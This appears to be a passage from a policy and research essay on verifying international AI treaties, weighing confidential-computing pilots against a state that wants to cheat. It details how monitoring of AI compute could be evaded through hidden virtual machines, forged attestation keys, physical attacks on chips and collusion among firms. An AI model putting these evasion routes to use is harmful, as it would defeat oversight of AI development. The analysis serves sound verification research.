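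Demonstrations that measure how honest machines behave can also help cheats. An operator that knows how many mismatches the verifier will tolerate can try to keep its violations below that number, or run its machines carelessly so that the verifier gets used to a higher one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that verification research in general could help evaders. The parties could limit the damage by agreeing in advance on a maximum fault rate and requiring closer inspection of any operator that exceeds it. To set that maximum sensibly, they would need existing measurements of honest machines, ideally on the kinds of chips that both states use.

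### People, and procedures that may outlast their usefulness

Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money. It needs FPGA engineers, cryptographers and specialists in data-centre networks, as well as diplomats and people who have worked on arms control. Demonstrations give these people something to build together, and a future inspectorate could recruit from among them. By the May workshop, there were research grants, a week-long hackathon in Cambridge and an incubator for new organisations, and Amodo, Lucid and RAND were hiring people to develop prototypes.

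Most of this activity is Western. Participants in the Berkeley workshop found an emerging AI safety community in mainland China but essentially no one working on AI verification for treaties. There have been some signs of interest since then. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the non-profit Safe AI Forum with Chinese and Western authors, discusses how to pursue research on verification that both countries could trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Neither is a joint trial. The OpenMined pilots brought together organisations from the United States, Britain and Singapore, so they gave little practice in negotiating procedures with a rival.

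Shared procedures can also lock in a weak design. Once lawyers have approved a system and engineers have trained on it, people have reasons to keep using it even after someone finds a better one. Attackers also have more time to study it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues warn of a similar risk, that adversaries can "teach to the test" against open standards.

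How long a design mistake lasts would depend partly on where it is. Harack and colleagues estimate that a new mechanism inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware, and a flawed one could take as long to replace. Devices outside the chips, such as network taps, might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, so a bad design should be much easier to correct.

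Harack and colleagues think verification can begin before the full system is finished. A treaty might at first require checks only after training runs end, and later add checks at earlier stages. Until then, a forbidden run could finish before it was checked. They also suggest using attestation and network monitoring in parallel, so that the failure of one root of trust would not defeat both. Governments could keep parts of their own tests secret, and anyone could offer rewards for finding flaws. Amodo likewise wants many teams to build competing designs instead of committing to one plan.

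These are good answers while the designs are still experimental. Once a treaty is in force, though, changing the procedure may require both sides to consent, and a state that benefits from a weakness has a reason to refuse. Proponents of early trials therefore need to be willing to abandon their designs before governments write them into an agreement.

### Having the tools before governments want them

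The most ambitious argument is that early research can make agreements possible that governments would otherwise dismiss. Harack and colleagues observe that a state often won't limit itself unless it can tell whether its rivals are doing the same. They argue that better verification therefore gives negotiators more agreements to choose from, and they believe new ways of checking missiles did this near the end of the Cold War. Shih, Song and colleagues apply the idea to China and the United States, where verification could allow more cooperation on risks that cross borders. They add that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

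Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. A government that suddenly wanted such rules because of an AI accident could not wait five years for the tools to be ready.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026). The signatories say these tools do not yet exist and asked for an international effort to develop them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed building such tools with the White House so that the government could choose to use them later.

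Diplomacy has also advanced, but not yet as far as verification. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both report these terms, and neither mentions inspections or any other way for either country to check the other's reports. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

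Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the talks were going ahead while President Trump publicly rejected such guardrails. Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. Sheehan would have each country improve safety for its own reasons and use the dialogue to learn how seriously the other takes the risks, which requires neither trust nor verification hardware. But Sheehan accepts that this approach may not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. Tools prepared in advance would be most useful at that point.

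The Berkeley participants disagreed about whether tested, deployable verification tools would change leaders' decisions. Those who thought they might pointed to people who consider the AI race reckless but support it anyway, usually because they expect rivals to keep racing regardless. Verification would directly address that worry. Others argued that governments currently consider the rewards of faster AI worth the risks, and that being able to verify a slowdown would not by itself change their minds.

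Cankaya's argument for preparation holds however this disagreement is resolved. If leaders become convinced for some other reason that AI poses an extreme danger, and little time remains, their ability to reach any agreement could depend on research that is already complete. Preparation can therefore be worthwhile as insurance, even if the tools never persuade anyone to negotiate.

Preparing a verification system early helps only if the system works when it is needed. Leaders in a hurry would be tempted to adopt whatever was available, and a system with trained staff and a record of smooth pilots would look ready whether or not it could withstand a state's efforts to defeat it. Harack and colleagues put the limits of confidential computing at the top of their list of research needs, especially its resilience to extremely sophisticated cyberattacks.

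## The case that they say little about a state that owns the chips

Critics object mainly to what the pilots left out. A state under inspection could take its own chips apart. It might control or distrust the company that made them. It could give orders to many of the firms a verifier would like to rely on, and it would own far more machines than any pilot examined.

Baker and colleagues come closest to criticising a particular trial. They cite the 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute as an existing use of confidential computing, but add that there are reasons to expect current versions of the technology to be hackable. This is a judgement about the chips, and neither they nor the other critics discussed here claim that a named pilot created false confidence.

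### An owner with a laboratory

Customers who rent protected machines have to trust the cloud provider to secure the hardware against physical attack, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. Treaty inspectors can't rely on the same trust, because the provider is the state under inspection or answers to it.

In October 2025 researchers defeated the attestation of current server hardware with cheap equipment, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*. AMD plans no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection for virtual machines, according to its security notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that attacks of this type are out of scope.

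This is a reasonable policy for a commercial product, since most customers can rely on physical security. But the 2024 pilot ran on an AMD processor and the Gemini pilots on an Intel one, so all of them depended on protections that the makers do not guarantee against an attacker with physical access to the machine. This hardly mattered for AVERI, but an inspector in a rival's data centre would have to assume that the owner had at least considered attacking its own machines.

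Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, notes that a state could also test attacks in secret on replicas of the inspected system and use only those that had proved reliable. The inspector would not see the attacks that failed in testing.

Better protection against tampering would help, but nobody has yet shown that it can stop a state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges. The paper reports on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

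Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. That number is ambiguous, because a company can try to fix a flaw once it has been reported. More worryingly, experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that chip companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products.

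### Keys that belong to a manufacturer

A state might not need a laboratory if it could get the manufacturer's help. Gloria Z explains that anyone who has a chip's secret key, or who can certify a new key, can in principle sign a valid report about any software without possessing the chip. The evaluators in the OpenMined pilots had to trust AMD, Intel and NVIDIA not to let that happen.

Between the United States and China, any choice of chip would give one side a reason for suspicion. If China inspected an American data centre full of NVIDIA chips, the certificates would come from a company that the American government could pressure. American inspectors would have the same problem with Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced a form of confidential computing, but an American inspector would have little reason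 to accept Huawei's word about a Chinese government project.

American chips in a Chinese data centre would suit the American inspector better, but China would then be running its most secret models on hardware designed by its rival's companies. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses a related fear about the verification hardware it proposes. A state could hide a weakness in such devices and later use it to shut down a rival's AI chips or introduce small errors that slow the rival's research without revealing the cause.

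The pilots did not run into this problem, because all their participants were willing to rely on American chipmakers.

There are partial remedies. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible for the verifier, rather than the manufacturer, to approve a chip's system software. Gloria Z suggests requiring keys from several parties, or using physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny accidental differences in its silicon. With these functions, the manufacturer would not have to generate a secret and burn it into the chip. These measures would make a leaked or forged key less useful, but would not reveal a weakness that somebody had designed into the chip.

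### Separate companies, one government

The pilots were safer because different organisations did different jobs. Microsoft could have forged a report in 2024 only with a technical attack or help from a chipmaker with a reputation to lose. Google did more of the jobs itself in 2026, but Intel and NVIDIA were still separate companies.

Gloria Z observes that under a treaty some of these parties may be the same entity, or at least be more likely to collude. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the operator is a government working with all its domestic companies.

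Several ordinary safeguards become much weaker when the inspected state owns the chips. For example, when outsiders cannot rebuild a program into an identical copy, developers often use an outside service such as GitHub Actions to build the program and sign a record of what went into it. This reassures customers because the service has no stake in the transaction. If the service belongs to a company that the inspected government can command, the inspector still has to trust the operator.

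Suppose that a fraud needs the help of three companies, and that each has a 10% chance of agreeing to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.1%. If one government can instruct all three, the chance is close to the chance that the government gives the order. (The 10% is invented.)

States are also better than companies at keeping large secrets. Petrie and Aarne expect a company deceiving its regulator to involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might talk, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. They think a state could use hundreds of specialists. Baker and colleagues think involving so many people would give the verifier an opportunity, since it could interview staff, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary espionage. They accept that nobody knows how well this would work, because it depends on how many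 accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

Cankaya makes an equally harsh assumption about the verifier, that an inspecting government might conspire with its own companies to steal the operator's model weights, code and training data. Google had little reason to fear this from AVERI. A state that did fear it would try to limit what inspectors could see and touch, so they would have to detect cheating with less information than a friendly host would give them.

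### The machines that nobody attested

The evaluators in the pilots needed to know what happened to their own prompts inside one protected environment, and had no reason to ask what Google's or Microsoft's other machines were doing. A treaty verifier would have to ask, and would need an exact answer. In Gloria Z's data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, a hidden 1% was enough to reach 10^24 operations in about 116 days, which would breach the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That 1% could be 100 GPUs set aside permanently, or all 10,000 used for about 14 minutes a day. The operator would not need to break any chip's security if it could do the work in a second virtual machine that sent no reports.

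The data centre could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year, and a forbidden run of 10^24 operations would be roughly 0.3% of that. To rule out one such run, a verifier would have to account for about 99.7% of the year's computing. (If the hidden GPUs reached only 40% of their full speed, as is common in large training runs, the run would use about 0.8% of the year's chip-hours.) For a state with a million GPUs, the verifier would have to account for about 99.997%.

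Even honest data centres have interruptions that make such precise accounting difficult. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. If a data centre with 10,000 GPUs were interrupted as often, and each interruption left the whole site idle for half a minute that the operator could not account for, the missing time would use up the entire 0.3%. The operator would need some way to prove that the idle machines had been idle.

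Spot checks on the operator's records do not solve this. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records, however large the data centre. But a virtual machine that keeps no records leaves no false records for the verifier to check. Spot checks can expose it only if something outside the operator's control has recorded all the activity.

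Verifiers could also look for signs of hidden work in a site's power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes programs that use such signals, along with readings from inside the machines, to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud environments. Nobody has systematically tested the programs against an operator that disguises its training as something else, so this result has the same weakness as those from the pilots.

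### Cankaya's case against mutually trusted chips

Cankaya thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from these criticisms that engineers should build better chips. The working paper recommends giving very low priority to any general-purpose processor or AI chip that two rival states are both supposed to trust.

The main reason is that nobody knows how to prove that a complicated chip contains no hidden weakness. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip during manufacture without adding circuitry or changing its layout, and Cankaya writes that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. In a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single method of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Engineers cannot patch such weaknesses once the chips are in use. By Cankaya's account,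 three decades of work on electronics for nuclear inspections produced mutual trust only in extremely simple circuits.

Cankaya would instead let each side rely on electronics it made itself. The only parts both sides must trust would be simple enough to inspect. An optical splitter, for example, can be two glass fibres fused together so that the same light travels down both, with no logic in which anyone could hide a trick.

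In this design, a device that the verifier trusts computes hashes of the traffic in and out of the AI machines and sends them to the verifier. A splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can check that it contains the correct hashes and no stolen data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator takes the underlying data into a sealed computing environment on its own site, where each side's computer repeats the work and checks whether the work complied with the rules. A result leaves only if the two computers agree.

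Repeating AI work takes powerful chips, and neither side may be able to make one that it fully trusts. Cankaya proposes having an untrusted chip redo the calculation while a small trusted device checks the result. The trusted device sends the chip the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed answer, then compares the two answers itself. Because the chip doesn't have the claimed answer, it cannot fake a match.

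If Cankaya is right, rival states should not build on the foundation that the OpenMined pilots tested, however many more pilots succeed. The same goes for the signed training statements of Chantasantitam and colleagues. Some of the experience would still be useful, because rivals would have to agree on the programs that run in the sealed environment, and agreeing on code took most of the time in OpenMined's pilots. Cankaya would also allow hardware keys and tamper-evident seals as extra protection, as long as nothing depended on them alone.

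Taps, the alternative to attestation, also have serious gaps. They work only if guards and sensors ensure that no cable or radio signal bypasses them. Cankaya and colleagues leave secret data centres out of scope, and these would defeat taps as completely as they would defeat attestation.

Verifying training is another difficulty. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account that Cankaya reviewed in draft, says the design is mainly for running finished models. To check a training run under typical conditions, the operator might have to turn over the entire data centre and repeat the work from the last saved copy of the model. Newer training methods, in which groups of machines work separately for long periods, might let the verifier check one group at a time, but the account offers this as speculation, and a treaty that limited training would need firmer evidence that it works.

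Attestation, by contrast, already runs on commercial hardware, but it requires rivals to trust the wrong people. The alternative design removes much of that trust but is still a working draft.

### Repairs, open designs and guarded sites

The history of the iPhone gives some support to Gloria Z's view that most faults in protected chips can be fixed. In the early and middle 2010s, people commonly broke the iPhone's protection against unapproved system software. Baker and colleagues quote a more recent assessment that publicly known methods work only on phones that have not been updated for several years.

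Apple could send its improvements to phones as software, but flaws in an AI chip's hardware usually stay until somebody replaces the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Repairs also depend on the manufacturer wanting to make them, and AMD has said it does not plan to address the physical attacks of October 2025.

Fixing a flaw may not make earlier evidence trustworthy either. Gloria Z advises verifiers to treat earlier versions of a chip's firmware (its built-in software) as insecure as soon as researchers discover a flaw in them. A commercial customer can update and carry on, but a treaty verifier would also have to consider whether the other state had already known about the flaw, and whether last year's reports could still be trusted.

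Open hardware is the main hope for avoiding such surprises. Petrie and Aarne have worked out one version in detail. A small, separate "guarantee processor", with a design that anyone can examine, would watch the data going in and out of an AI chip and check it against agreed rules. The processor would sit in an enclosure designed to reveal tampering. In their preferred design, the verifier would have to trust only the processor and the enclosure, not the AI chip's internal workings.

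This considerably narrows the dispute with Cankaya and colleagues. Neither proposal relies on the AI chip itself for trusted evidence, as the pilots do. They disagree about whether rivals could come to trust a shared device that is small, purpose-built and openly designed. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could create mutual trust in some components and add a layer of defence, though their own design does not rely on that trust. Petrie and Aarne accept that the inspected state might help to design and make the devices, and could introduce a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat. They say such flaws may be very hard to guard against.

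Slow deployment is a drawback of the more thorough versions. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready by 2027. They estimated that if manufacturers built it into new AI chips, those chips would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace the older ones in frontier AI development. Devices added to existing chips could be in use sooner, but they might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

Critics may also be asking for more security than a treaty needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the right standard is hardware that reveals tampering, as in International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, rather than tamper-proof hardware. Petrie and Aarne likewise want the drawbacks of cheating to outweigh its benefits. They say the Biological Weapons Convention added to the drawbacks of secret violations without perfect verification. The example is awkward because the Soviet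 Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme in breach of the convention.

The lower standard does make inspection more practical. Suppose a treaty requires every GPU to attest, so an operator has to tamper with 100 of its 10,000 GPUs to hide forbidden work. If tampering always leaves a visible trace, an inspector who examines about 300 GPUs at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If the operator had a million GPUs and altered the same number, the inspector would need to examine about 30,000. Both samples are 3% of the chips, which is manageable at one site but an enormous job across a country. Inspection would also find nothing if the operator had hidden the work in a second virtual machine and left the hardware alone.

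Guarding the site deals more directly with the owner's physical access to the chips. Cankaya considers monitoring the building essential for the foreseeable future. Guards or cameras would record who enters and which devices they handle, sensors would detect suspicious radio or sound signals, and inspectors would remove randomly chosen components for examination. The owner could then no longer work freely on the installed machines, though it might have altered some before the monitoring began.

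Baker and colleagues would combine such measures in layers, with some checks inside the chips, some in separate devices and some that rely on people. Two independent layers that each miss half of cheating attempts would together miss only a quarter. Cankaya adds that layers work especially well against a state that needs to stay undetected, because it fails as soon as one layer exposes it, while an open attacker can try again after each failure.

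This is a good reason to keep attestation as one check among several, but a weaker defence of the pilots, which relied mainly on the chips' signed reports for evidence about the state of the machine. The other layers also lack the precision needed in the hidden-computing example. Baker and colleagues warn that devices outside the chips have to infer what the chips are doing, and that even at their best they suit only agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing. They expect tolerating such a share to be easier early in an agreement. As AI developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, and as states acquire more chips, ever smaller hidden shares will matter.

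## What success with a willing operator shows about an unwilling one

Proponents and critics of the demonstrations mostly agree that the pilots worked and that nobody tried to cheat. They disagree about how much such a success should change anyone's confidence that a similar system would catch a state that did cheat. Basic probability theory settles much of this disagreement.

### How far a friendly success moves the odds

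A result supports a claim to the extent that the result was likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives the usual measure of this support, which divides one probability by the other:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

Here P(A | B) means the probability of A if B holds. To update an earlier opinion, multiply its odds by the ratio:

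odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

How strongly a success supports a claim depends only on how many times more likely the success was if the claim is true than if it is false. A success that was 95% likely either way is no evidence for the claim.

Suppose someone thinks it 10% likely that a verification system would catch a cheating state. (All the probabilities in these examples are invented.) A friendly pilot of the system would succeed 95% of the time if the claim is true. It would also succeed 90% of the time if the claim is false, because a system that a state could defeat will usually run perfectly well for an operator who leaves it alone. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and after a success the probability is

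(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%

The same person might also give a 50% chance to the claim that two organisations can run a private evaluation together. A pilot would again succeed 95% of the time if the claim is true, but only 10% of the time if it is false. The ratio is 9.5, so a success raises the probability of this claim from 50% to about 90%, while barely changing the probability of the earlier one.

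Success has little effect on the claim about states because we assumed that an insecure system would pass 90% of its friendly pilots, not because the starting estimate was pessimistic. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 51%. A proponent might argue that the 90% is too high, because careful engineers tend to build systems that are both usable and secure, so a smooth pilot is a sign of good work in general. But even if an insecure system would pass only half of its friendly pilots, success would raise a starting estimate of 10% to only about 17%.

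A successful pilot could also lower the probability that a design is secure, because strict security makes a pilot harder to complete. The Gemini pilots went ahead partly because the evaluators accepted some code that nobody had inspected, and a design that forbade this might have failed. If secure designs passed 80% of pilots with willing operators and insecure designs passed 90%, a success would lower a 10% probability that the design is secure to about 9%.

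A failed pilot is more informative than a successful one. A system that does not work for a willing operator will not work against a cheat either, so failure counts against both claims. With the original numbers, failure is 5% likely if the system would catch a state and 10% likely if it would not, so a failure lowers the probability that it would from 10% to about 5%. Success is expected about nine times in ten, so it can raise that probability only slightly, in this case by half a point.

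Strict likelihoodists, who accept only ratios with objectively defined probabilities, would reject these calculations. The hypothesis that the system would miss a cheating state covers many possibilities, from a leaked key to a second virtual machine, and the probability of a successful pilot under that hypothesis depends on how much weight each possibility gets. The figures therefore express a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that a weak system usually works when its operator is willing.

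### Why early pilots are worth more

A system can catch a cheat only if it works at all, so the chance that it would catch one is a product of two others:

P(catches a cheat) = P(works at all) × P(catches a cheat | works at all)

A pilot run by a willing operator provides evidence almost entirely about whether the system works at all. Before the system is built, an observer might give it a 30% chance of working and, if it works, a 10% chance of catching a state that cheats, for an overall chance of 3%. If a pilot can succeed only when the parts work, one success raises the chance that the system works to 100% and the overall chance to 10%. Further successes of the same kind don't raise it any higher.

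This is a good argument for the 2024 pilot. Trask and colleagues knew of no earlier practical test in which two organisations used the H100's protected mode for an AI evaluation, and they described GPU enclaves as still in public beta. It was reasonable then to doubt that the parts would work together, but much less so after the Gemini pilots. Treaty negotiators would therefore learn very little from another evaluation of one model on similar hardware.

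A trial with a willing operator could still be very useful if it tested something new. For example, nobody in the demonstrations described earlier attested a large training run spread over many machines. A willing operator could show whether that is possible, but the result would not change the second factor.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) sets a minimum standard for evidence that leads to a harsher verdict. By this standard, data that agree with a claim are not evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement and had little ability to find flaws. Mayo calls such cases "bad evidence, no test".

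Mayo's examples include clinical trials at Duke University that used a predictive model to choose patients' chemotherapy. A whistleblower reported that the model's developers had removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When researchers elsewhere kept the test data properly separate, the model predicted no better than chance. The verification pilots involved no such misconduct, and their organisers said openly what they were testing. But the pilots also left out attempts to cheat, the cases in which the system was most likely to fail.

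Mayo and Spanos (2006) turn the idea into two conditions in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. In their example, a student's very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that the student has mastered the material if it would be extraordinary for someone who hadn't mastered it to score as well.

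With the invented numbers, two organisations that could not work together would have failed the pilot 90% of the time, so it was a fairly severe test of whether they can. A system that a state could defeat would still have passed 90% of the time, so the pilot was a weak test of whether the system could withstand a state.

So the pilots are very weak evidence about states on the likelihood account and no evidence on Mayo's. The difference reflects an old dispute among statisticians. Mayo's *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018) objects that likelihood ratios favour hypotheses tailored to the result. If someone shuffles an ordinary pack of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds, the likelihood ratio favours the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis of a normal pack by a factor of 52. The same would happen with any other card and a trick pack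 made up entirely of that card.

The statistician Richard Royall accepted this result. He separated three questions: what an observation shows as evidence, what to believe after it, and what to do. The card does favour the trick pack, but hardly anyone should believe in it, because it was so improbable to begin with. Mayo's worry still applies to anyone who reads about a successful pilot and then thinks of an ambitious claim that would have predicted it. The claim that verification that protects secrets will work between rival powers fits the Gemini result perfectly, but so does the claim that it works only between friends.

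Royall's distinction between belief and action also applies here. A government could reasonably pay for more research on a system it thinks has a 10% chance of catching a cheat. It would need to think the chance was far higher before it relied on the system and limited its own AI programme.

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, criticise Mayo's account for neglecting the alternatives to a claim. Their example is the claim that 90% of swans are white. One white swan is enough to decide between this claim and the alternative that all swans are black, but it hardly helps if the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white, in which case a researcher needs a large sample.

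Capable people may disagree about what the pilots show because they are comparing the same result with different alternatives. An engineer who had feared that the processor, the GPU and the evaluation software would not work together is right to see strong evidence in a successful pilot. An arms control official who had always assumed they would work together, but fears that a state will forge the reports, sees almost none.

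Van Dongen and colleagues want researchers to make risky predictions, which they illustrate with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A forecast of rain in Turin on three days of a 30-day month can come true in 4,060 ways, while a forecast of rain on the third, fourth and seventh can come true in only one, so the second is much more impressive if it is right. The claim "Attestation is promising for treaties" is like a forecast of some rain next year, because almost any pilot would be consistent with it.

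### Security claims that nothing could refute

Resistance to attack is hard to test, even deliberately. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because a successful attack may still come. Herley draws a conclusion from this that is uncomfortable for both sides of the dispute about verification.

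One successful attack disproves the claim that a defence is enough to keep attackers out. But nothing can disprove the claim that a defence is necessary, because a system that has done without it for years may not have been attacked yet. Herley mentions using a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, which does not refute the advice to use a longer one.

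The proponents' most ambitious claim would be that attestation is enough to expose a cheating state. This claim is testable, and the physical attacks of October 2025 are already strong evidence against it for chips in their owner's possession. The pilots with willing operators could not have refuted it, because they included no attacks.

Some critics say that rivals must never depend on a complicated chip that both have to trust. They have good technical reasons, but experience could not show that this requirement is too strict. Even if two states relied on such chips for twenty years without a known breach, a critic could say that a breach had gone unnoticed.

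Demands of this kind tend to pile up until nobody can meet them all, because new attacks can add safeguards to the list and no observation can show that one is unnecessary. Herley cites a calculation that a person with 100 accounts who followed the standard advice on unique, random passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorising 1,362 places of π. Treaty designers may already have met a small example of this problem, since a security standard that requires encrypted traffic could conflict with network taps that need to read it.

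Herley's remedy is to state what would prove a claim wrong. "Secure against a sufficiently motivated attacker" fails this test because nobody can agree on when an attacker was motivated enough. A usable version might be that ten specialists with six months, a stated budget and their own copies of the chips could not produce a false report that the verifier accepts. One accepted forgery would refute that claim. Critics could be equally specific about what result would satisfy them.

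Formal proofs have the same problem, because each begins with assumptions about attackers. The training prototype's formal check, for example, assumes that nobody can extract a chip's keys. That assumption is at least refutable, since one extracted key would disprove it.

A treaty has one advantage over the systems Herley discusses, because it needs only a chance of detection high enough to deter cheating. Testers can estimate that chance through repeated trials, at least for the attacks they think of.

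### What carries over to a hostile operator

A simple way to sort the pilots' findings is to consider how each would change if the operator wanted the check to fail.

| Finding | Effect of a hostile operator | Value for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from encryption | Little, as the verifier can repeat the measurement on its own chips | A direct estimate for the same hardware and type of work |
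| Parts that do not fit together | Little | A direct warning |
| Staff time and approvals | Probably much higher | A minimum |
| Mismatches between honest runs | The operator can add faults or hide violations among them | A baseline for honest machines |
| Procedures for agreeing on code | The operator may dispute or exploit each step | A first draft, without the concessions made to friends |
| No leak or false report came to light | Everything changes | Almost none, because nobody tried to cause one |

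Trask and colleagues called their 2024 result a baseline for operations and procedure, and asked for research on how to avoid the half-hour or so that the participants spent reaching agreement. Two rival governments would need at least that long, and probably much longer.

Procedures that work between partners carry over to rivals less completely than they seem to. In the 2024 pilot, for example, both organisations could consult a shared log of every action recorded in the project. Such a log mainly helps partners avoid arguments about who did what. Rivals would use it as evidence, so somebody would have to show that nothing was missing from it, which the pilot gave no reason to test.

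### Does publishing a design build up evidence?

Proponents can reasonably reply that if a pilot's organisers publish the design for outsiders to attack and it survives for years, confidence in it should grow even though the original operator was friendly. Trask and colleagues give this some historical support, saying that published attacks on the older enclaves in ordinary processors helped those enclaves mature and increased public trust in them. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues more generally that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as scientific theories and mathematical theorems do.

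The reply is right that surviving attacks is evidence. How much evidence depends on what silence means. Suppose a sound design never has a reported break. For a flawed design,

P(no reported break) = 1 − P(someone looks hard) × P(they find the flaw) × P(they report it)

If those three probabilities are 50%, 40% and 50%, a flawed design still has a 90% chance of going years without a reported problem, so such a record raises an initial 10% probability that the design is sound to only about 11%. If they are 100%, 80% and 90%, a flawed design has a 28% chance of such a record, which then raises the 10% to about 28%.

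Publication alone does not ensure close scrutiny. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) made this point about companies that offer prizes for breaking their products. At $125 an hour, a conservative rate for a competent analyst at the time, a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks' work, which was not enough time even to examine the code. Nobody won the contest for an encryption method called FEAL, although cryptographers later broke it repeatedly. Schneier trusted methods that were interesting or widely used enough for experts to have studied them for years.

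Light scrutiny can even do harm. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes a client who designed an encryption method without any training. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day, the repaired version in two days, and then the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours the contract allowed. The client was delighted, but Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off, because the method's flaws were no longer obvious and a document now showed that experts had failed to break it.

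The software written for a single pilot is likely to get this sort of attention at best. The chips it runs on get more, because customers use them all over the world and security researchers can make a name by breaking them. Researchers have done so, and the evidence on whether the chips can withstand an owner with physical access is mostly unfavourable. That evidence comes from the attackers' work and would be just as good without the pilots. A pilot helps mainly by giving researchers a complete system to attack.

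The last probability in the formula, that whoever finds a flaw will report it, is the weakest point when the attacker is a state. Schneier imagines a burglar who gets into a house during a contest and decides to come back when the house holds something worth more than the prize. A government that could forge attestation reports would have the same reason to wait for a treaty.

Such a secret might last a long time. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports a RAND study of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. After a year, outsiders had found only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. At that rate, a state's private flaw would have about a 75% chance of going unnoticed by anyone else for five years. Brown, of the security company Exodus, told Motherboard that in practice such flaws last about a year on average and three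 at most. If his estimate is closer to the truth for AI chips, a few years of open scrutiny would be worth much more.

Even very long scrutiny can miss something basic. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their statement repeats the standard principle that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and says these weaknesses have always existed. Cryptographers had been able to look for them ever since the methods became public, whereas outsiders have had only a few years to study the H100's protected mode.

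## How policy analyses have cited the demonstrations

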